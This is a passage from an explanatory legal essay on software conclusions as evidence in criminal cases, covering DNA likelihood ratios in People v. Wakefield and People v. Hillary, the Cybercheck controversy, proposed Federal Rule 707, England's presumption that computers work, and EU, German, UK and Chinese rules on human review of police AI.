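**likelihood ratio = probability of the data if the accused contributed ÷ probability of the data if someone else did**

Suppose the program calculates a 50% chance that the unknown contributor has the values 12 and 16 at one locus. The accused has these values, and so does 5% of the population. The ratio for this locus is 50 ÷ 5, or 10. If the other 14 loci also have ratios of 10 and all the loci are independent, the program multiplies the fifteen ratios and reports one quadrillion. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the accused was not a contributor.

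To find the probability that he contributed, one multiplies the odds from the other evidence by the ratio. If the ratio is 1,000 and the only other evidence is that he is one of 10,001 men who could have been there, the odds before the test are 1 to 10,000. Afterwards they are 1,000 to 10,000, or 1 to 10, which is about a 9% chance that the DNA is his. If the other evidence had already made the odds even, the same ratio would raise them to 1,000 to 1, or a 99.9% chance. The program cannot determine which probability is right, because its calculation does not include the other evidence.

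Lawyers often confuse the ratio with those final odds, and judges do it too. DiFiore (2022), in *People v Wakefield*, wrote that it was 5.88 billion times more probable that the defendant had contributed to a sample than that an unrelated black person had. The program had found that *the data* were that many times more probable if he had contributed than if an unrelated black person had. If we began by suspecting everyone on Earth equally, a ratio of 5.88 billion would leave only about a 42% chance that the DNA was his. Nobody would start from that assumption in a real case, so the mistake does little harm when the ratio is this large. With a ratio of 1,000, the same mistake could lead a court to convict the man in the last example.

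Even certainty that the DNA is his would not prove him guilty, because he may have left it innocently. Very large ratios can also mislead because they usually don't account for human error. If a laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of swapping or contaminating samples in a way that falsely implicates someone, the evidence supports a ratio of at most about 10,000, even if the program reports a quintillion.

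### People v. Wakefield

In April 2010 someone strangled a man in his flat in Schenectady, New York, with the cord of a guitar amplifier. The state police laboratory found mixtures of DNA on the cord and on the victim's shirt collar and forearm. It considered the mixture on the cord too complex to compare with the DNA of the suspect, John Wakefield. For the mixture on the back of the collar, it calculated that roughly 1 in 1,088 unrelated people would also fit.

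Prosecutors then sent the data to Cybergenetics, the company that makes TrueAllele. Its program gave a ratio of 170 quintillion for the back of the collar and 5.88 billion for the cord. For the forearm, the laboratory's figure was 1 in 422 and TrueAllele's ratio was 56.1 million. The two kinds of statistic are not strictly comparable, but a jury would find TrueAllele's figures more impressive.

Wakefield's lawyers argued that the program was his real accuser because it had drawn its own inferences, which Mark Perlin, the company's founder, could only repeat in court. They wanted the program's source code, which the company kept secret, so that their experts could tell them what to ask Perlin.

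New York's highest court agreed with Wakefield that the report was *testimonial*, meaning that the company had made it for use in a prosecution, so he had a right to confront his accuser. But it held that the accuser was Perlin, who had testified, and not the code, which "is not an entity that can be cross-examined".

That reason is not very satisfying, since the defence was complaining about exactly this. The court gave a better reason when it pointed out how much people had done. An analyst had set the number of contributors and other parameters, and both Perlin and the analyst who ran the laboratory's tests answered questions at trial. But this reasoning will be weaker for a program that works with less human help. The appeal court below had seen this difficulty and, according to the New York Appellate Digest (2019), expressly left open the possibility that an artificial intelligence system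 might one day count as the maker of a statement.

The judges also disagreed about whether the method was sound enough to meet New York's test, which requires that the relevant scientists generally accept a technique. The majority relied on about 25 validation studies. Perlin had taken part in most, but other laboratories had conducted four independently, and the defence called no expert at the hearing. Judge Jenny Rivera thought it wrong to admit the results while independent scientists could not examine the code. She still voted to uphold the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming. Wakefield had told three people that he had choked the victim, and a witness had seen him trying to trade a laptop and a games console for drugs.

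At trial the defence's own expert, Gary Skuse, agreed that Wakefield's DNA was on the cord and the collar. He suggested that it might have got there indirectly, for instance through something Wakefield and the victim had both touched. Wakefield did not dispute that he had been in the flat. Even if the figure of 170 quintillion had been a trillion times too high, it would still have been strong evidence that the DNA was his, but it would not have been evidence of how the DNA got there.

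### People v. Hillary

In October 2011 someone strangled 12-year-old Garrett Phillips in Potsdam, in the north of the same state. Police suspected Oral Nicholas Hillary, who had dated the boy's mother. *Decision and Order DNA Analysis Admissibility* (Catena, 2016) describes what happened to a scraping from under the boy's fingernails, the only sample that might have linked Hillary to the killing.

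The state police laboratory could neither include nor exclude Hillary, and TrueAllele's result was inconclusive. Prosecutors charged him anyway. One of them emailed John Buckleton, a developer of STRmix, to ask whether he could quantify the strength of the evidence, and told him in the same email that the smaller part of the DNA mixture appeared consistent with the defendant. Buckleton's institute in New Zealand then ran the data through STRmix and got a result that prosecutors wanted to present to the jury.

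STRmix has six settings that depend on the laboratory that processed the sample. A laboratory normally finds them by running samples from known people through its own equipment. The New York laboratory had never done this for STRmix, so Buckleton estimated the settings from other sources. He acknowledged to the court that this was only the next best practice. He set the rate of stray fragments to zero, although a higher rate would have helped Hillary, presumably because some of the peaks that matched him could then have been accidental.

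Judge Felix Catena found that scientists generally accepted STRmix, but he excluded its result because nobody had validated the program for this laboratory's data. A court may know that a program is generally good without knowing whether it works well on the input it received.

Catena then tried the case without a jury and acquitted Hillary in September 2016. Cybergenetics' *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016) claims that TrueAllele had used all the data and "showed he wasn't there". The judge recorded only that TrueAllele's result was inconclusive. Cybergenetics was also writing about its main competitor.

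Two DNA analysis programs can agree on whether a suspect contributed to a sample but differ greatly on how strong the evidence is. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) examines a federal case in which both programs indicated that the suspect had *not* contributed. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 in favour of that conclusion, while TrueAllele gave ratios between 1.2 million and 16.7 million. If the other evidence had put the odds at 100 to 1 that the DNA was his, STRmix's result would have reduced the probability to about 81%, and TrueAllele's lower figure would have reduced it to about 1 in 12,000.

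Thompson concludes that such results rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions" and that laboratories should test the programs on samples closely resembling those in the case. Critics replied that the two programs had received different inputs, and that their outputs become more alike when the inputs do. The critics may well be right, in which case the number a jury hears depends a good deal on how someone prepared the data. A defence lawyer can usefully cross-examine that person, even if she can't cross-examine the program.

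### Cybercheck

DNA programs at least have published equations and many tests on known samples to support them, far more than Cybercheck had. Cybercheck's Canadian maker, Global Intelligence, sold it to American police as a fully automated process that searched public online data, assembled a suspect's "cyber profile" and placed that profile at a crime scene. The company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified at a trial in November 2022 that 345 law enforcement agencies had used it.

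In 2021 deputies in Midland County, Texas, were investigating the murder of a woman whose burned body lay in a roadside field. Cybercheck reported, with a stated accuracy of 97.25%, that a suspect's profile had connected to a wireless printer near the scene on the day the body was found. That figure means little unless someone has tested the product on many people whose whereabouts were known and counted its mistakes. It is also hard to see where the information could have come from, since a printer does not normally publish a list of the phones that pass it.

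Experts in open-source intelligence, which is research using publicly available information, told *Wired* that much of what the reports contained would be impossible to get that way. Stephen Coulthart, who runs an open-source intelligence laboratory at the State University of New York at Albany, read several reports and some of Mosher's testimony. He thought either the company had achieved something out of science fiction or it was selling nonsense.

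Defence lawyers discovered the problems largely by investigating Mosher rather than the software. In Boulder County, Colorado, Mosher told a court that he had testified as an expert in two Canadian cases about child abuse images. The defence hired private investigators to look into his background, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. In April 2024, lawyers for two men accused of murder in Akron, Ohio, alleged that he had lied under oath about his expertise. They also demanded Cybercheck's code. Mosher did not answer reporters' detailed questions about the allegations, and the company declined to comment while cases were pending. Ohio prosecutors eventually decided not to use Cybercheck reports in several murder cases.

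In New York, state police cited Cybercheck in 2023 when they charged a man named Holley with a murder committed twenty years earlier. News 12, a local television channel, obtained messages showing that a police investigator knew county prosecutors had concerns about the Cybercheck evidence.

Full automation made the product easier to sell. It also made the results harder to question, because no analyst had looked at the data and could describe it. Requiring a human reviewer would have helped little if that person saw only the finished report. Someone needed to ask for the underlying records and check that they existed.

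### Proposed Rule 707

In federal courts, a party calling an expert witness must show under Rule 702 that, more likely than not, the expert's testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts and comes from reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule covers an expert who relies on software, but it doesn't clearly apply if a party offers the software's output without an expert, for instance through a police officer who, as Furman puts it, merely "pressed the button". Osei could then tell a jury about the match even if nobody in the courtroom understands how the system works.

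A committee of judges and lawyers that drafts the federal rules of evidence proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The basic idea is that machine output should have to pass a reliability test if the same testimony from a human witness would. Daniel Capra, the law professor who assists the committee, explained this idea in 2024, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*.

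The version published for comment in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert and that would have fallen under Rule 702 if a witness had given it. The judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The rule exempted simple scientific instruments.

Many of the comments were about scope. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, the Berkeley law professor whose work on machine evidence influenced the draft, preferred "computer-generated conclusions". Her phrase is better because it covers the inferences software makes, which are the source of the problem, and leaves out simple printouts such as bank statements.

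Others thought the rule unnecessary. The American Bar Association called it redundant because existing rules on expert testimony can handle computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). In U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), one witness said he had searched the case law and found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that AI evidence is already offered without experts, especially in criminal cases. Published rulings are a poor guide to how often this happens, because there may be no ruling if the defence doesn't object or the defendant pleads guilty.

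The Washington Legal Foundation also feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable machine evidence. Roth answered that the rules already let them offer it without an expert. She seems right about the law, though a new rule might still make lawyers think of trying it.

In May 2026 the committee rewrote the proposal to cover only "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system had reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances other proof could be enough. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. According to the explanatory note, judges should usually check whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances, whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated it, and whether others could reproduce or audit the result.

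The drafters would have courts focus mostly on the tool itself. No person would have to repeat the machine's inference, and good validation studies could make up for the fact that nobody can explain it. But the drafters accept that jurors may trust a machine too much, so they suggest in the note that judges warn jurors that such evidence can be wrong.

The new definition also has problems. It covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", words taken from a 2020 statute on AI policy. Lawyers could dispute whether a DNA likelihood ratio is any of these.

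Even a well-drafted Rule 707 would not cover every use of machine conclusions in criminal cases. It would probably not have applied to Cybercheck when Mosher testified as an expert, because Rule 702 or its state equivalent already covered his testimony. It would not govern arrests, warrants or plea bargains. It would bind only federal courts. State courts hear most American criminal cases, though many states copy the federal rules.

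The rule is now far from adoption, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. The committee decided in May to consult technical experts before going further, and the judges who supervise it took no action in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule is necessary.

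Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would close the gap differently, by expanding hearsay to include statements by AI (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026). The rule that stops Osei from repeating the neighbour's answer would then cover the software's too, unless an exception applied. This would be simple, and lawyers already know the framework. The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because its normal remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine software. Bellin can reply that hearsay law has long had exceptions for statements that are reliable enough without cross-examination. But to decide which AI statements deserve an exception, courts would need much the same evidence of reliability that Rule 707 would require.

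### The English presumption that computers work

English courts, by contrast, presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The prosecution therefore does not have to prove that its software is reliable until the defence gives the court some reason to doubt it.

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could rely on its output. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found this impractical as computers became more complex, and Parliament repealed the section. The old presumption about mechanical instruments then applied to computers too.

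The Post Office scandal showed the harm that a machine's false conclusions can do at trial. Horizon, the accounting system in post office branches, reported shortfalls that often did not exist. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that involved its data. The people who ran the branches could see that the figures were wrong but not why, and the Post Office did not disclose what it knew about the system's faults. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament cancelled most of the others by statute in 2024.

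Under the presumption, a defendant has to produce evidence of a fault before she is entitled to much help in finding one. But restoring section 69 alone would not have been enough. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords let a store detective who was not a computer expert vouch for a shop's computerised tills. The Post Office could presumably have met the section's requirement by finding an employee to say that Horizon seemed to work.

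The presumption fits AI even less well, because a program can work as its developers intended and still be wrong. A face search, for example, can put an innocent lookalike at the top of the list without malfunctioning. A court therefore learns almost nothing about whether the man in the picture is Keller by presuming that the computer worked properly.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice began asking for evidence on whether to change the presumption. It suggested that reform should cover evidence that software generates, but not material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. Face matches would therefore be covered. The ministry stopped taking responses that April. It had not yet proposed a new test, so it had not settled whether prosecutors would have to prove that software was reliable in every case or only when the defence objected.

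## What human involvement do existing laws demand?

Rules of evidence govern what a court may hear. By then, software may already have led police to watch, stop or arrest someone, so legislators have also written rules for those earlier steps. American statutes on face matches mostly require police to have evidence besides the match. European, British and Chinese rules more often require a person to take part, but they differ on when that person must act and how much of the software's work the person must check.

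### The European Union's basic rule

The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 sets out how police and prosecutors in the European Union (EU) may handle personal data, and each member state must write it into its own law. Article 11 (*CHAPTER II Principles*, 2020, in the British government's online copy) requires member states to prohibit decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them.

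The prohibition has a large exception. A member state may pass a law that allows such decisions if the law includes safeguards, at least the right to obtain human intervention. So a country could let software freeze a suspected fraudster's bank account, provided he can get an official to look at his case, though he might spend several days without money before that happens. If the decision rests on especially sensitive data, such as a biometric face template, the law must also include suitable measures to protect him.

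Article 11 does not specify how much a human must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. When software matches Keller's face and Detective Osei arrests him, the arrest is formally her decision, even if she only copied the name into a form. European data protection authorities addressed this problem in guidance, revised in 2018, on a similar rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers businesses and most other public bodies. They wrote that a token gesture is not enough, and that the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

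The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, went further in *SCHUFA* (2023), also under the GDPR. A German credit agency scored how likely people were to repay a loan, and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that the score was an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise nobody would have to answer for the score, because the agency could deny making the lending decision and the bank could deny calculating the score. The same reasoning would fit a police force that arrests nearly everyone its software matches, although *SCHUFA* did not concern the police.

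### What the AI Act already forbids

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds prohibitions on certain AI practices and requirements for "high-risk" systems, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with this year's amendments. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements, which include most of the rules on human oversight.

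One rule prohibits using AI to assess the risk that a person will commit an offence if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Profiling means evaluating someone by automatically processing their data. A program that rated Keller a likely burglar based only on his age, debts and neighbourhood would break this rule.

In this rule, "solely" refers to the grounds for the prediction, whereas in the directive it means that no human is involved. An inspector's approval therefore cannot make the prediction of Keller's future burglaries lawful. The Act lets AI support a human's assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. The picture from the yard could be such a fact, but Keller's debts could not.

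It is less clear whether the prohibition would cover software like the US Border Patrol's, which flags drivers by their routes. Analysing a person's movements is a form of profiling, and the driver may have done nothing else to attract attention. But police could argue that the software detects smuggling already under way rather than predicting future crime. The Act's introduction also exempts tools that use known trafficking routes to predict where customs officers will find drugs, as long as the tools do not profile individuals. Software that picks out one driver seems closer to what the prohibition was meant to stop than a map of busy smuggling roads.

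Another prohibition covers police use of live facial recognition and other live biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for a suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The list includes murder and armed robbery but not ordinary burglary, so European police could not scan a railway station for Keller.

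Even for a listed crime, police may use live identification only if the member state has passed a law permitting it. A judge or an independent authority must also approve each use. In an emergency, police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete the results if it is refused. The Act also forbids basing any decision that has an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output.

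The wording of that last rule supports two readings. Police could argue that a decision no longer rests solely on the output once an officer has compared the faces and agreed with the software. Defence lawyers could reply that police need separate evidence, as the federal judge in Kentucky demanded in Osorio's case. The defence's reading would protect people better, because when the software picks a lookalike, the officer may well see a match too.

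### What the EU postponed

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in an annex to the Act. Those uses include law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The legislators explained that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

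The delay affects several rules on human oversight. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias as something overseers should stay aware of. Article 26 requires the police force or other user to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

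Article 14 adds a stricter rule for biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a trained examiner wrongly confirms a lookalike 20% of the time. If two examiners' mistakes were unrelated, both would wrongly confirm the lookalike only 4% of the time. But both look at the same blurred picture and the same similar face, so the figure would lie between 4% and 20%. It would be nearer 20% if the second examiner knew the first's conclusion. The Act's introduction makes the check fairly light, since one of the two may be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system to log their confirmations automatically.

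A member state may exempt law enforcement entirely from the two-person rule if the requirement is disproportionate under its law. The people with the most to lose from a false match may therefore get less protection than customers of a private company that uses the same software.

Article 26 also regulates later biometric identification, in which police search recorded pictures or video. Police looking for a particular suspect or convicted person must get approval from a judge or another authority beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need approval to first identify a potential suspect if objective facts link the search to the offence. So Osei could run the picture from the yard through a database of custody photographs without approval. She would need it only if she then searched the city's recorded footage for Keller.

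This exemption has a practical reason, since police often need a name quickly. But the known American wrongful arrests also usually began with a first search for an unknown person. At that stage, the Act's protections would be the two-person check and a ban on adverse decisions based solely on the match. If a member state waived the check, only the ban would remain.

The European Union's amended timetable gives older systems even more time. A high-risk system that was on the market before December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A model counts as on the market once its first unit goes on sale, so a police force could buy an unchanged 2027 model in 2029 and use it until the 2030 deadline without the requirements applying.

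The amended Act does not affect the Law Enforcement Directive, so Article 11 of the directive still applies to every police force in the EU. But Article 11 is too vague to replace a rule that specifies how many people must check a match and what authority they need. Anyone affected by a high-risk system will also have a right, subject to exceptions, to a clear explanation of its role in the decision. That right depends on systems being classified as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use it before December 2027.

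### Five in six hits were wrong

The most detailed European account of what a human reviewer must do comes from a case about air travel. Under a separate 2016 directive, airlines send the booking records of passengers flying into or out of the EU to a national passenger information unit. The unit's software searches all of these records, not only those of suspects, for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

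A Belgian human rights group challenged the system. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that the system seriously interfered with privacy but let it continue under strict conditions. *CJEU Case C-817/19*, from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), records that the court found nothing that made the directive invalid, because the judges could interpret it in a way that respected fundamental rights.

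The software first compares each booking with databases of wanted people and objects, or with criteria that officials have set in advance, and reports any match as a "hit". A member of the unit must then review each hit individually before anyone passes it to the police. According to the judgment, this review found that the software was wrong about at least five in six of the people it identified in 2018 and 2019.

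Some of these mistakes occur because nobody verifies booking data before the software uses them, so a misspelt name can resemble that of a wanted person. The figure combines hits from databases with hits from criteria, so it does not show how well the criteria work alone. It also does not show how many of the remaining travellers had done anything wrong, because reviewers decided only that the police should look at them.

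The Court of Justice did not think this error rate made the system useless, since it had already helped to identify dangerous passengers. But the judges wrote that its suitability "essentially depends" on the human check working properly. They therefore described the check in some detail:

- The unit needs clear, objective criteria for reviewing hits, so that its staff do not each apply their own.
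- The reviewer must look for discrimination as well as mistakes.
- The reviewer may not pass a hit on unless the review leaves something that could support a reasonable suspicion.
- The unit must keep records of both the automated search and the review.
- The police may not act on the automated result alone, and must prefer the reviewer's finding where the two conflict.

The reviewer has to find grounds for suspicion that would stand up without the hit, which is much more than signing off on it. A European unit that followed the judgment could not hand a traveller to the police just because the software flagged the trip as unusual. In the American whisper stops, by contrast, officers can act on a flag and give an unrelated traffic offence as the reason.

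The judges also interpreted the requirement that criteria be "pre-determined" as excluding self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. Suppose officials decide to flag passengers who paid cash the day before departure and carry no luggage on a route that drug couriers use. A reviewer can check each of these facts. But if the system detects that recent couriers often chose aisle seats and starts counting aisle seats against passengers, no official has approved the new criterion. The criteria must also take account of facts in the passenger's favour, which might include travelling home with his children.

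It is less clear how the ruling applies to a model that developers train once and then leave unchanged, as they do with many modern AI systems. Its criteria are arguably fixed in advance, because it does not learn while in use. But the judges also worried that nobody might be able to explain why an AI system had reported a hit, which would leave a reviewer little to check and the traveller little to challenge. An unchanging neural network with millions of parameters has the same problem. The judges' reasons therefore seem to exclude opaque models even if they never change, but not a model simple enough to write down as a short list of rules.

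The judgment gives travellers unusually strong rights once they know they have been affected. The authorities must make sure that a traveller can understand how the criteria and the program work, so that he can decide whether to go to court. They need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. If he sues, he and the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria, unless state security is at risk.

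Travellers can use these rights only if someone tells them about the hit. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, argued that the judgment seems to require authorities to notify people whose hits a reviewer has confirmed. At the time, neither the directive nor most national laws expressly imposed this duty. Without notification, a traveller whom police searched at the airport would probably think it was just bad luck.

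### Germany's sliding scale

The rules described so far mostly concern what happens after software has picked someone out, but Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has also limited when police may run it. The case concerned platforms that connect police databases and search them together. Police in the state of Hesse used one called hessenDATA thousands of times a year. Hamburg had passed a law allowing one but had not yet used it.

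On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down the parts of two state laws, in Hesse and Hamburg, that allowed police to use automated data analysis as a precaution against future crime. *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the court's summary of the judgment, explains that such analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data it uses, including innocent people whom police may wrongly treat as suspects because of what the software finds. The court accepted that the analysis could be lawful and useful, but the two laws put almost no limits on the data or methods police could use and did not require a specific enough danger.

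The full judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court (2023) relates the justification police need to how far the software goes beyond what they asked it. The burglary gives a rough idea of the scale, if we suppose that police expect the burglar to strike again:

1. Osei enters Keller's name, and the platform finds his records in several databases. This is simple cross-checking and the mildest form of analysis.
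2. The platform then follows links from Keller to his phone contacts, their cars and their addresses. The interference grows with each further step, though a limit on how many steps the software may take without a human prompting it reduces the interference.
3. Osei enters no name at all, and the platform looks for statistical oddities in everyone's records. This is considerably more serious because nothing connected these people with a danger before the search.
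4. The platform rates how dangerous Keller is. The court regarded such machine evaluations of a person as particularly serious.

For serious interferences, police need an "identifiable danger" to something as important as life, limb or liberty. Specific facts, not just general experience, must show what kind of incident might happen, that it could happen within a foreseeable time, and which people are likely to be involved. For milder interferences, the law need only require either an identifiable danger or an especially important interest to protect. For the mildest, where the software only speeds up what officers could realistically have done by hand, it can be enough that police use the data for a permitted purpose.

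The German court allowed self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards, whereas they are banned for passenger data. The judges feared that such systems could move so far from what people had programmed that the state could no longer oversee them. They also required written reasons in each case for analysing particular data to prevent crime.

This approach addresses a weakness of the directive. An officer who reviews every result can make a decision less automated, but she cannot undo the search of everyone else's records. The German rule applies even when the software flags nobody, but it does little to ensure that a reviewer catches a false result, which the passenger-data ruling addresses more fully. A good law would need to cover both the search itself and the review of its results.

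The court judged the laws by what they permitted, including uses that were not yet technically possible. Hamburg had tried to limit its law by calling the process "interpretation" instead of "analysis", but the judges did not think this made clear that the software could only report matches and not replace the officers' own analysis. They did not decide whether lawmakers who require an identifiable danger in every case must also limit the data and methods.

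Hamburg's provision became void at once. Hesse could keep using its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest. In the meantime, its police needed specific facts suggesting that someone had committed a particularly serious crime and that similar crimes would follow, and they had to explain this in writing each time. Hesse's parliament passed a new version that summer.

Other states used the judgment as a guide to writing laws that would survive in court. Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reports that on the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister announced he would prepare a legal basis for the state's own analysis system, VeRA, and take full account of the court's requirements. Bavaria's parliament passed the law in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg's approved similar powers in November 2025. VeRA, like hessenDATA, runs on software from the American company Palantir.

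The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties group that brought the Hesse case, also took part in the Hamburg case alongside journalists, lawyers and law students, as its *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution* describes. It filed constitutional complaints against North Rhine-Westphalia's law in 2022 and Bavaria's in July 2025. The group objects that such analysis can draw in people who are in police files only as victims or witnesses. The 2023 judgment partly supports this objection because the court criticised Hesse and Hamburg for not separating such people from people the police had reason to suspect.

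All of this concerns state laws on preventing crime. German police investigate crimes that have already happened under the federal Code of Criminal Procedure, which the court did not review. The same principle could apply there, but a burglary gives police a specific reason to search, which they lacked in the precautionary searches.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

The United Kingdom copied Article 11 into its law while it was still an EU member. Under those older rules, police could not take a significant decision by automated means alone unless a law required or authorised it, according to *Right not to be subject to automated decision making*, guidance from the ICO, the data protection regulator. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced this with a looser rule, fully in force since 5 February 2026.

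Under the new sections of the amended *Data Protection Act 2018*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This improves on the directive because a meaningless signature clearly does not count. But the Act hardly explains "meaningful". It only requires people to consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. A minister can decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful involvement. A future government could therefore make the standard much stricter or weaker without passing a new Act.

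The old prohibition now applies only to decisions based on sensitive data, which include biometric data used to identify someone. Software could not decide by itself to take serious action against Keller because of a face match, unless he had explicitly consented or a law required or authorised the decision. If the decision relied on his van's movements instead, the police could automate it as long as they informed Keller and let him comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

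These safeguards do not apply where an exemption is needed to avoid obstructing an investigation or prejudicing the prevention, detection or prosecution of crime. Much police work fits that description, so police will often be able to avoid the safeguards. When they use the exemption, they must reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable", with meaningful human involvement.

Police have good reason not to tell a suspect that software has just put his van on a watch list, since he might destroy evidence. The exemption also requires human review when Keller cannot ask for it, but the review comes after the decision, and the Act sets no fixed deadline. If a patrol stops the van twenty minutes after the software lists it, and a detective reviews the listing the next morning, the police may have complied with the Act even though nobody checked the software's reasoning before the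 stop. Keller might never learn about either decision.

The ICO guidance also notes that police rarely make solely automated decisions with adverse results. A machine's conclusion usually reaches an officer before anything happens to the suspect, so English arrest law matters more here than data protection law. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996), the House of Lords held that an arresting officer must personally suspect the person, on grounds in the officer's own mind that a reasonable person would find sufficient. An order from a superior is not enough, but the officer may rely on what others have told her, and in *O'Hara* a short briefing was enough. A court would have to decide whether a software alert can take the place of that briefing.

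### China's rule for judges

China's rule is the simplest and in one respect the strictest. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (December 2022), a policy document that applies to courts nationwide, forbids AI to take a judge's place in deciding any case, however far the technology advances. AI results may serve only as a reference, and whoever makes the decision is responsible for it.

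This rule would apply however low AI's error rates fell. That brings it closer than any of the European laws to Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument for human judgment, although the document bases the rule on judges' responsibility rather than on the idea that judge and accused could change places. The court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated the principle to the national legislature in March 2026. According to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), he described AI's role as assistive and stressed that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

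The same document strongly promotes AI. The Supreme People's Court wants software that helps review evidence, find similar cases and draft legal documents, and that warns when a decision departs from the usual standards. A judge who disagrees with the software keeps the formal power to decide, but she may have to explain herself to superiors who received the warning, so she may find it easier to agree. This could make sentencing more consistent, but it could also turn the software's output from a reference into something close to an instruction.

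The opinion requires judicial AI to be testable and explainable, but has the relevant authorities examine it rather than the defence. It lets "users" refuse or stop AI assistance. A defendant who uses a court's chatbot might count as a user, but the text does not clearly allow him to stop a judge from using AI in his case.

The rule also does not cover the police. The Blavatnik School of Government finds that China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings, so the court's opinion applies alongside general rules on criminal procedure and data protection. If police software identifies a suspect, the opinion does not require an officer to check the result before an arrest. Brazil's resolution on AI in the courts does not cover the police either, as the stadium case showed.

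### The rules side by side

The table gives the position at the end of 2026, except for the AI Act's postponed requirements.

| Law | What is banned | When a human must act | What the human must do | What the affected person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Solely automated decisions with serious adverse effects, unless a law allows them with safeguards | Before the decision, or at the person's request if a law allows automation | Take part in the decision; the article does not say how | At least human intervention |
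| AI Act, in force since February 2025 | Predicting a person's crimes solely from profiling or traits; live biometric identification outside three exceptions | Before live identification, or within 24 hours in an emergency | A judge or independent authority approves the use; police may not rely solely on the output | No right to human review under these prohibitions |
| AI Act, postponed to December 2027 (2030 for many existing systems) | Untargeted biometric searches of recordings; adverse decisions based solely on a match | Before anyone acts on a match | Two people separately confirm it, unless national law exempts police; some searches also need official approval | An explanation of the system's role, with exceptions |
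| EU passenger-data ruling | Systems that change their own criteria without human review | Before a hit goes to the police | Look for errors, discrimination and grounds for reasonable suspicion, and keep records | To understand how the criteria work, and to examine them in court unless state security is at risk |
| German data-analysis ruling | Broad analysis without an identifiable danger, unless a statute narrowly limits data and methods | Before the analysis | Give written reasons for analysing the data | Legal protection and independent oversight, with details left to statute |
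| UK Data Protection Act, as amended | Solely automated significant decisions using sensitive data, without consent or legal authority | Before the decision if the ban applies; otherwise on request, or soon afterwards if police use the exemption | Have "meaningful" involvement | Information, a chance to comment, human intervention and a way to contest, unless the exemption applies |
| Chinese court opinion | AI deciding a case in place of a judge | When the court decides | Make the decision and bear responsibility for it | No clear right to stop a judge from using AI |

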